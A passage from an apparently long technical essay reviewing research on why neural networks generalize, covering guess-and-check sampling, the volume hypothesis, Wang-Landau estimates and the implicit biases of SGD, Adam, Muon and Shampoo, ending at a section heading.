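In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to classify 10,000 MNIST digits as odd or even. They identified a function by its outputs on 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions were compatible with the training data. To estimate P_OPT, they trained the network between 10⁴ and 10⁶ times, depending on the experiment, starting from new random weights each time, and counted how often each function appeared.

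They couldn't estimate the posterior by drawing random weights, since practically no draw would get all 10,000 labels right. They used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, whose correlations depend on the architecture and on how similar the inputs are. Once the outputs for the training images are set to their labels, standard formulas give the distribution of the outputs for the test images. They drew a million samples from this distribution and turned each into a list of odd-or-even answers.

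The two methods largely agreed. The Gaussian process got 1.61% of the test images wrong on average, and networks trained with SGD got 1.88% wrong. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior's probability. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The two probabilities of a common function usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the data has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

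Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for image-recognition networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several relatives of SGD, including Adam. To test whether changing an architecture would shift both probabilities, they added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image. The most accurate function became more likely under both methods. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because of the bias in the parameter-function map, and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect.

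The agreement is less detailed than the figure of 10³⁰ functions suggests. Some test images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so two methods with the same error rate on each image would give whole functions similar probabilities. Functions with many errors are also too rare to appear in a million training runs. Mingard and colleagues could therefore only conjecture that these functions are as unlikely under SGD as under the posterior.

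A more common objection is that the Gaussian process describes a network exactly only if its layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the result therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues had chosen wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit. They also cited Wenzel and others, who used a different method to approximate the posterior of finite networks and found larger differences from SGD.

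### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the approximation with a "guess and check" procedure, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until a draw classifies every training example correctly. That draw is an exact sample from the posterior, whatever the width of the network. With small training sets, networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD, and so did networks found by pattern search, another method that uses no gradients.

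These results led to the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks generalize mainly because weights that generalize well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the data. Small differences in a region's width can produce very large differences in its volume. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, a region twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue that simplicity is a better starting point than the volume of good solutions. Whether a function generalizes well depends on the data it is later applied to, not only on the network and training set. In their view, when the true rule is simple, the bias towards simple functions gives good solutions their large volume.

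Guess and check is extremely slow. If each network's answers were like coin flips, getting n yes-or-no labels right would take 2ⁿ draws on average, which is about 65,000 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. Experiments with it are therefore limited to two classes and a handful of images.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison within those limits and came to a different conclusion. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s, on 16 images to tell zeros from sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' initialization, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. Peleg and Hein then switched to Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, and SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because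 the scale of the weights doesn't affect a ReLU network's answers.

The large initial weights had in effect stopped SGD early. They make the outputs large, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then barely changes the weights, and the boundary between the classes stays close to the training images. With smaller initial weights, SGD continues to push the boundary away from the images. The toy network above shows a similar effect when gradient descent continues after the first fit.

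In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from weights that guess and check had found. These weights already fit the training data perfectly, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The functions that generalize best must therefore fill only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits 16 images.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks, using LeNet, a plain fully connected network, and a small residual network, with up to 32 training images. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guess and check gave about the same accuracy at nearly every width, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while SGD's accuracy either fell too or stayed level. They attribute this effect to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

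Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check, but they compared networks with equal error after dividing the outputs by the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. They therefore relied on plain test accuracy, which doesn't depend on the choice of divisor.

Even the narrowest LeNet generalized well after SGD trained it on 400 images. Good weights for it therefore exist, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only a few training images. Peleg and Hein left open whether a different optimizer could.

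### Why more data might help random weights

Sixteen or 32 examples may be too few for a fair test. Pakman and colleagues describe an argument from earlier theory for why guess and check should improve with more data. Suppose the true rule has a prior probability p. Guess and check would come across it after about 1/p draws on average, if it had not already stopped at another function. In effect, then, it chooses among about 1/p candidates. A bad candidate, which gets a fraction ε of all inputs wrong, fits n random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn). The expected number of bad candidates that fit is therefore at most about

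e^(−εn) / p

and this falls below one when n exceeds ln(1/p)/ε.

For example, if a rule has a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰ and a candidate counts as bad when it errs on at least 10% of inputs, the formula allows about 44 million bad candidates with 32 examples. That number falls to one at about 208 examples, and every 23 more divide it by ten. A simpler rule has a higher prior probability and needs fewer examples.

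To study larger training sets, researchers use methods from statistical physics that estimate volumes of weight space without relying on randomly drawn weights to fit the data. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used one of these methods on a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among weights with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with network depth.

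*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four tasks, with training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples. At low training error, the most common networks generally did better on test data than those that SGD and similar methods found. This goes further than the volume hypothesis requires, since it implies that the optimizer can make generalization slightly worse. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

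Test accuracy may not capture everything that an optimizer changes. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had all learned a modular arithmetic task (sums that wrap around, as on a clock). Some came from the high-volume region and others from training with AdamW, a version of Adam. After memorizing new, noisy data, the networks from the high-volume region still got about 95% of the original test questions right, while the AdamW networks got about 75%. The optimizer had therefore affected how well the networks retained the original task when they were trained further.

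### Width and depth in a solvable case

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves how width and depth affect guess and check in a simplified model called matrix factorization. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. There are fewer sums than entries, so many tables fit, but the hidden table has a simple structure called low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner builds its table by multiplying several matrices of weights, sometimes with a non-linear function in between. The size of these matrices corresponds to the width of a network, and their number to its depth.

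For activation functions such as tanh, where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, guess and check gets worse as width grows. In the limit, it does no better on the unmeasured part of the table than a single random draw that ignores the data. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the difference in performance between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. A product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers, so fitting some of the sums provides no information about the rest. Earlier theory showed that gradient descent succeeds in one such case, with two matrices, no activation function and small initial weights. In that case, the useful bias comes from gradient descent and its small initial weights rather than from the volume of good solutions.

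Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices comes close to rank one, so an untrained deep factorization already has the right kind of structure. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the number of matrices d grows, the chance that guess and check fits the data but fails to generalize falls at least as fast as 1/d. In this case the architecture supplies the useful bias, so gradient descent is unnecessary.

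The theorem about width is consistent with the Gaussian-process results, in which very wide random networks handled digits well, because the inputs in the two tasks are related differently. Each column of the hidden table corresponds to a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common, so a wide network's output for one gives no information about its output for another. In the digit task, two images of a seven resemble each other, and a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs.

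The proof about depth assumes a hidden table of rank one, no non-linear function, and weights rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size. The proof about width holds for a fixed tolerance in fitting the data, and guess and check might work with a stricter one. Alexander and colleagues' experiments, on five-by-five tables with 15 measurements, showed the same two trends.

### Counting networks at 30, 300 and 600 examples

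Pakman and colleagues proposed that the size of the training set explains why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. They tested this on networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. The basic network had 75,958 weights, one with an extra layer had 76,282, and a wider one had 151,862. The networks sorted MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures into ten classes, with training sets of 30, 300 or 600 examples.

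The team wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training examples and Q test examples right. When A equals the size of the training set, the Q with the largest count gives the test accuracy that guess and check would most probably reach. There are 2^75,958 settings, too many to count directly, so the team used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics.

Coins illustrate the idea. Ten coins can land in 1,024 ways, of which 252 give five heads and only one gives ten. Someone who keeps turning over coins at random will see five heads often and ten heads almost never. If they refuse moves towards common results often enough, they can make every number of heads equally frequent, and the amount of refusal needed reveals the counts. The algorithm finds that amount as it goes along:

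1. Set every estimate of g to 1, every visit count to zero, and an adjustment factor F to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random (usually three to nine) and work out the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). The walk always accepts a move to a result that seems rarer and often refuses a move to one that seems more common.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current result by F, which discourages the walk from returning there, and add one to its visit count.
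5. Once the walk has visited all the results about equally often, reset the visit counts and replace F with its square root. Stop when the logarithm of F is at most 2⁻¹⁷.

The large early value of F drives the walk into regions it would otherwise never reach, and smaller values later refine the estimates. The team ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between them. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band ten percentage points wide around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours.

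For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that stores a real number for each weight, updates it with gradient steps, and uses only its sign when the network computes. The steps were computed with Adam, using either the whole training set (full-batch) or small batches (SGD). The table gives percentage test accuracies in the order random weights / full-batch / SGD.

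| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
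| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Networks trained with SGD did better than random networks in every case, but the gap shrank with more data. It was 16.7 to 27.4 percentage points with 30 training examples and 6.7 to 11.7 with 600. The test accuracies of random networks also clustered more tightly around their peak as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate.

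Most of the change came between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six comparisons, though by less than the usual variation between training runs. The full-batch lead shrank in five of the six.

A lead in percentage points also has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. The ratio of errors rose with more examples on MNIST but fell on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the basic network with random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as the full-batch version with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, its ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratios for the other two networks changed in the same direction on each dataset.

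The number of examples can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Yang and colleagues' MNIST task used 250 images, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues still found SGD well ahead. The two groups used different networks and different kinds of weights, and either difference might matter. The effect of width is also unsettled. In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, random weights did better in the wider network. Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect, and Alexander and colleagues proved that it was harmful in their model.

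If the trend with data continues, a network trained on plenty of data would get its prior mainly from its architecture and initialization. The optimizer would matter most on questions that the data barely cover.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for a language model, and even Wang-Landau sampling took weeks on tiny networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) introduces a faster method that starts from a single trained network. It picks a random direction in weight space and finds how far the weights can move that way before the network's predictions change by more than a set amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the region where the network behaves almost the same. Weighting that region by the initialization distribution gives the probability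 that a random initialization falls inside it.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that chance at one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a number with 360 million zeros. The number is so large mainly because the model has so many weights, with an average of nearly 12 zeros per weight.

A few very long directions can account for nearly all of a region's volume, and random sampling usually misses them, so simple estimates are far too small. Scherlis and Belrose looked for the long directions using records that Adam keeps during training, which made their estimates much larger. They still don't know how close these estimates are to the true volumes.

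They also compared two image networks with about 3.4 million weights each. They had "poisoned" one by training it to fit the training data but do badly on a separate set of images. The region around the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But this comparison covers only the regions around two networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that a type of solution can fill a large total volume even if each region is small, provided there are enough regions.

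Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably isn't equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. They consider a weaker claim more realistic, in which the volume of a low-error region determines how often training ends up there, while the optimizer affects where in the region it stops. The architecture and initialization would then account for the large differences between solutions, and the optimizer for the finer ones.

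The direct comparisons between trained and random networks all use networks far smaller than a frontier model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a million times as many as Pakman and colleagues' largest network, whose weights each held a single bit. The comparisons also rely on networks that fit all or nearly all of their training examples. A language model never does, because most text can continue in more than one way. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This would almost exactly measure how likely SGD is to produce the behaviour, and researchers could compare it with the probability that random weights produce it.

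## Which solutions do different optimizers prefer?

SGD's close agreement with random sampling suggests that the architecture supplies most of a network's bias. Even so, changing the optimizer can reverse a network's answer to a question the training data leave open. SGD tends to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes it never learns the complex ones. Adam and Muon take steps of a different shape, and in several experiments they produced networks that relied on different features of the same data.

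### Simple patterns first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early progress a far simpler model could have made. They trained networks to sort images into two groups, such as animals and objects. Throughout training they compared each network with a linear classifier, which, like a perceptron, only checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. They measured the overlap as

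μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Y is the correct label, F is the network's answer and L is the linear classifier's answer. I(F; Y) is the amount of information that F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the amount it adds once L is known. If the network has learned nothing beyond the linear rule, I(F; Y | L) is zero and μ equals I(F; Y).

In one task with CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels when the network first matched its accuracy. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. μ then stayed level even after the network had fitted every training example, which indicates that the network kept the simple rule as it learned more complex patterns.

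Other networks never use more than the simple rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each example had 50 inputs, any one of which was enough to predict the label. For one input, the first class lay above zero and the second below, so a single cut separated them. The other 49 were "slabs", in which the two classes alternate in bands, so a classifier needs several cuts. To find out which inputs a trained network used, the team shuffled an input's values among the examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple input, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 slabs. Networks trained on images of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck likewise ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

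The two studies' results probably differ because the simple rule leaves more error in one than in the other. A linear classifier gets many of Nakkiran and colleagues' images wrong, which leaves error for SGD to reduce. In most of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the simple input predicts every label, and once the error is close to zero, so is the gradient. This can't be the full explanation, because in another test the networks used only the simple input even though it predicted the label just 95% of the time and each slab predicted it perfectly. They scored about 95% on new data but at least 98% on the training data, so they had memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

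Adam-type optimizers also learn simple patterns first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained image networks mostly with AdamW and checked the result with SGD. They defined simplicity by the statistics of the data. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the way that pairs of pixels vary together is second-order, and so on. Their tests rest on two ideas:

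- If a network uses only low-order statistics, giving pictures of one class the averages and pairwise statistics of another should change its answer. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of such edited pictures to the class that had supplied the statistics, where chance would give 10%. Later in training this figure fell, often to below chance.
- Removing the higher-order statistics should do such a network no harm. The team generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, some networks classified these blurs more accurately than real photographs.

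Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They generated nonsense text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The models became good at predicting the single-token text first and the pair text slightly later, then got worse at both as they learned more about real language. The larger models eventually improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer a passage's token statistics from its earlier tokens. Performance followed almost the same curves across random seeds.

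### What each optimizer does with a gradient

The three optimizers use the same information about the error but turn it into different steps. Let W be the matrix of weights in one layer, G its gradient and η, as before, the step size. In simplified form, the rules are:

- SGD: W ← W − ηG
- Adam: W ← W − ηM/√S
- Muon: W ← W − ηPQᵀ, where M = PΣQᵀ

M is a running average of recent gradients, and S is a running average of their squares. Adam divides each entry of M by the square root of the matching entry of S. When the gradient is steady, the result is close to +1 or −1 for every weight, so all weights move about equally far, whether their gradients are large or small. Muon treats M as a whole matrix. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, and Muon sets all of these strengths, which Σ holds, to one. Implementations approximate this with a few matrix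 multiplications because computing the exact split at every step would take too long.

Suppose a layer has four weights and a steady gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) to four times its length and (1, −1) to twice its length. The table shows the step each optimizer subtracts, leaving out η.

| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
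|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD learns twice as much along the stronger direction as along the weaker one, Muon learns equally along both, and Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, learns nothing along the weaker direction in this case.

### One training point and two answers

These differences in update steps can determine what a network predicts. A linear classifier with weights w predicts plus if its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is positive. Its margin is the score of the training point it most narrowly gets right, divided by the size of w. The division is needed because doubling the weights doubles every score without changing any predictions. The size of w can be measured in more than one way, such as by the L2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), or the L∞ norm, which is the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|.

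Take a single training point, (3, 1), with the label plus. The gradient from this point is always a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent that starts from zero produces weights proportional to (3, 1). Adam makes both weights move equally far, which gives (1, 1). Each is the best direction by one of the two measures:

| Direction of the weights | L2 margin | L∞ margin | Score of the new point (1, −2) |
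|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), gradient descent | 3.16 | 3.33 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| (1, 1), Adam | 2.83 | 4.00 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Training with gradient descent labels the new point (1, −2) plus, while training with Adam labels it minus, even though both use the same data and architecture and classify the training point (3, 1) correctly. The architecture has little influence on the new point's label. Among weights drawn from a bell curve that treats all directions alike, about 55% of those that classify (3, 1) correctly label (1, −2) plus. Muon gives the same label as gradient descent here because a matrix with a single row has only one direction to strengthen.

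The same preferences appear with many training points if a linear rule separates the classes. With the usual training error, the weights grow without limit, so their direction is what matters in the end. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest L2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction with the largest L∞ margin when it computes each gradient from the full dataset. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can instead approach the largest L2 margin on some datasets when it uses one example per step. Adam's bias therefore depends on the batch size and the data as well as the update rule.

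Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the theory to networks with several layers in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. In their setting, Muon's margin uses the spectral norm, the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. They proved that the weights approach a direction that meets the standard conditions for a maximum margin, though the maximum may be only local. The proof requires a step size that shrinks over time, weights that settle into one direction, and a smooth network in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, which aren't smooth. But in a test on 2,048 handwritten digits, with both ReLU and a smooth alternative, gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and a close relative the largest L∞ margins, and Muon the largest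 spectral margin.

Gronich and Vardi trained until the error fell to one part in 100 million. Language models never fit their training text that closely, so the theorems only suggest how an optimizer's bias might affect these models.

### Shortcuts and shared rules

A spurious feature is one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else, such as the water behind a duck. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that networks trained with Adam rely on such features less than networks trained with SGD. Their theory considers points in a plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent one. On new points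 from the same clusters, Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate.

The gap was much larger when the team changed the data after training. They trained networks to distinguish zeros, which had a red patch in the corner, from ones and twos, which had a green patch, then swapped the colours. The network trained with Adam classified 86% of the altered images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD. Adam also did better on six benchmarks with spurious features, including birds on misleading backgrounds and online comments where mentions of religion or race correlate with toxicity.

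One of the six adapts Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles so that the digit matches the label in 95% of the training images and the photograph matches it in all of them. The team grouped the test images by what the digit and the photograph showed. In the group where each network did worst, the network trained with SGD was right 0.8% of the time and the one trained with Adam 14.2%, so even with Adam the networks mostly followed the digit. When the team retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71% and 85%, which shows that both networks had learned something about the photographs and that Adam's had learned more.

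Shah and colleagues had tried Adam and another adaptive optimizer on two of their slab datasets, with four activation functions, and every network still used only the simplest input. Different tasks may explain the disagreement, since telling a zero from a one is much easier than learning a pattern of seven alternating bands. Adam seems to help a network learn a somewhat harder feature alongside an easy one, but perhaps not a very hard one.

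Muon departs further from SGD's tendency to learn one thing at a time. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain why in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, using a two-layer linear network. Suppose the data contain two patterns, with strengths 9 and 1. Under gradient descent, a pattern grows at a rate that depends on its strength and on how much of it the network has already learned, which is almost nothing at first. A pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to get started, so the weak pattern takes nine times as long as the strong one. Under a simplified Muon, both layers grow at a steady rate in all directions, so their product grows as the square of time and reaches s after a time proportional to √s. The network starts learning both patterns at once and finishes the weak one in a third of the time the strong one takes.

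This makes training faster, but the network no longer passes through simpler solutions. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where that does harm. In one, a network had to pass on the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources to seven destinations. Each source encoded the numbers differently, but the correct output for a number was always the same. The network saw 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. It also gave the right outputs for the other 35 when trained with SGD. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but failed on the rest because it had memorized each combination separately.

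A small transformer behaved similarly. It was trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and then tested on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it did almost as well on −2 as on 2, but with Muon it did badly on −2. Introducing the training data in stages didn't improve the result with Muon, but making the weights learn in a set order did.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that SGD is not always worse with spurious features. They marked each handwritten digit with a bright pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. At its best point in training, SGD did better than both Muon and Adam. When the team made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Learning the strongest feature first helps when that feature is the digit but hurts when it is the shortcut.

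Larger experiments favour Muon. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image networks on ImageNet and two language models of up to 354 million weights. With equal training budgets, the networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. They also had a higher effective rank, meaning that their internal signals spread over more independent directions. Ruan and colleagues connect this with the better transfer, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues saw a high effective rank in the network that failed to generalize and interpreted it as a sign of memorization. Both readings could be right, because a wide range of separate features is useful when a new task needs some that the old task didn't, but harmful when one rule covers all the cases. Ruan and colleagues left SGD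 out of the language comparison because it doesn't train such models well, so nobody knows what a large language model with SGD's bias would be like.

### Choosing an optimizer for its bias

Researchers usually judge optimizers by speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should also design optimizers to produce particular kinds of solution. The optimizer helps determine which of the functions an architecture could compute can be reached by training. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find the weights for many computations because the gradient vanishes.

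The main experiments use Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, whereas Adam adjusts each weight separately. The researchers trained small networks from identical starting weights with Shampoo, SGD and AdamW on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The networks trained with Shampoo retained the most accuracy on the earlier versions. In a second test, networks learned the digits two at a time. At the end, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still recognized some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's step size didn't close the gap.

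The networks trained with Shampoo had a lower effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues had predicted this, and they believe a lower rank reduces interference between tasks. Muon, by contrast, raised the effective rank in both studies that measured it, even though Gronich and Vardi point out that Shampoo takes the same kind of step as Muon when its memory of past gradients is switched off. The memory may explain the conflicting results, or the difference between small networks that learn several tasks in turn and larger ones that learn a single task may explain them. No one has run an experiment that would distinguish these explanations.

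Pascanu and colleagues also show that the line between architecture and optimizer is partly a matter of description. An existing method called Powerpropagation replaces each weight θ in a network with φ|φ| and trains φ instead, which leaves many weights close to zero. If g is the gradient with respect to θ, a small gradient step changes φ by −2η|φ|g. That changes θ by about 2|φ| times as much:

Δθ ≈ −4η|φ|²g = −4η|θ|g

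An engineer could get the same bias by changing the optimizer instead of the architecture, making each weight's step proportional to the weight's size. Pascanu and colleagues raise this equivalence as an objection to their own position, since it suggests that engineers could build any such bias into the architecture. They reply that some biases are easier to express in the optimizer, and that a company adapting a finished model can no longer choose its architecture but can still choose how to fine-tune it.

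### Is the optimizer's share of the bias small?

*SimBa* (2024) recounts that researchers first attributed simplicity bias mainly to SGD and later found that the architecture contributes too. The optimizer's contribution looks small on new data that resemble the training data. Adam's lead on the clusters was a third of a percentage point, and both SGD and AdamW learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones. The contribution looks larger in cases that the training data leave open, such as when the colours were swapped and Adam led by 19 points. SGD and simplified Muon also fitted the same 14 combinations perfectly but disagreed about the other 35.

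The cases that the training data leaves open matter more here than average accuracy, because the prior decides them. But the largest differences between optimizers come from small networks and from tasks that researchers designed to reveal them. None of these experiments shows how often the choice of optimizer would change a frontier model's answer.

If the optimizer supplies part of a network's prior, that part can change in practice, because developers change optimizers. Muon trains almost twice as fast as Adam, according to studies that Ruan and colleagues cite, and developers now use it for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. They can also switch optimizers during a run. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that, in a test on handwritten digits, a network that used Muon for 40 steps and then Adam reached the highest final accuracy. SGD,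 Adam, Muon and Shampoo share a more durable feature. They all start from the gradient of the training error, so each can favor one perfect fit over another only through the path it takes.

Switching optimizers doesn't necessarily improve the prior. Developers adopted Muon mainly for its speed, and any change in how their models generalize was a side effect. To choose an optimizer for its better assumptions, they would need to know which answers are right in cases the data don't cover. In the example with one training point, someone who knew the correct label for (1, −2) could add it to the training data, and both optimizers would get it right.

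## How much of the starting bias survives training?

Training data can override a learner's prior on any question the data bear on, often after surprisingly few examples, but the prior keeps its full influence on other questions no matter how long training lasts. Experiments on trained networks fit this pattern. Ordinary training recipes can erase the effect of the initial weights' size on accuracy, but differences between random seeds and between architectures persist where the training data do little to correct them.

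### When data overrule a prior

Suppose a learner's prior makes a wrong function f about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as the true function g. If f errs on 10% of inputs, it has a 0.9 chance of getting each random training example right, while g gets them all right. By Bayes' rule, the average odds of f over g after m examples are

2²⁰ × 0.9^m

and these fall below even at 132 examples. Every doubling of the starting odds adds only about seven examples to that number.

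The average is over possible training sets. In any one of them, the odds stay at 2²⁰ until the first example that f gets wrong, then drop to zero. There is a 90% chance that f gets at least one of the first 22 examples wrong. The average takes longer to fall because the odds are still 2²⁰ in the few training sets where f has made no errors.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint of their study of networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of factor to model how data act on a network's prior. The factor, (1 − ε)^m, depends on a function's error rate ε and the number of training examples m, but not on the architecture. As m grew, the factor peaked more sharply around the complexity of the target function. With enough examples, two networks with different priors should therefore come to favour functions of similar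 complexity.

Bayes' rule also limits the total cost of a bad prior. P(D), the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the whole dataset, is a sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the term for the true one:

P(D) ≥ P(g) · P(D | g)

Taking logarithms gives

log₂ 1/P(D) ≤ log₂ 1/P(D | g) + log₂ 1/P(g)

The left-hand side is the learner's total prediction error in bits. The first term on the right is the error of someone who knew g from the start. A learner that gave g a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰ therefore does at most 30 bits worse in total than that person, whether there are a thousand examples or a billion.

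Convergence theorems extend this result from predictions to beliefs. If a Bayesian learner gives the truth a prior probability above zero, and the data can distinguish the truth from every alternative, its posterior probability for the truth approaches one. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a similar result holds for a continuous range of hypotheses, except for a set of possible truths to which the prior gives no weight. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who see the same data will eventually make nearly the same predictions if they initially agree about which events have probability zero.

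The condition that the truth has a non-zero prior probability is not always met. It fails for the first agent in the urn example, and for the three-unit network when the true function is x². A language model of a fixed size is also unlikely to match exactly the process that produces human text. When an architecture can't compute the truth, data can only favour the closest approximations it can compute, and these may differ between architectures.

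The theorems also describe ideal Bayesian learners, which networks trained by gradient descent resemble only in part.

### Questions that the data leave open

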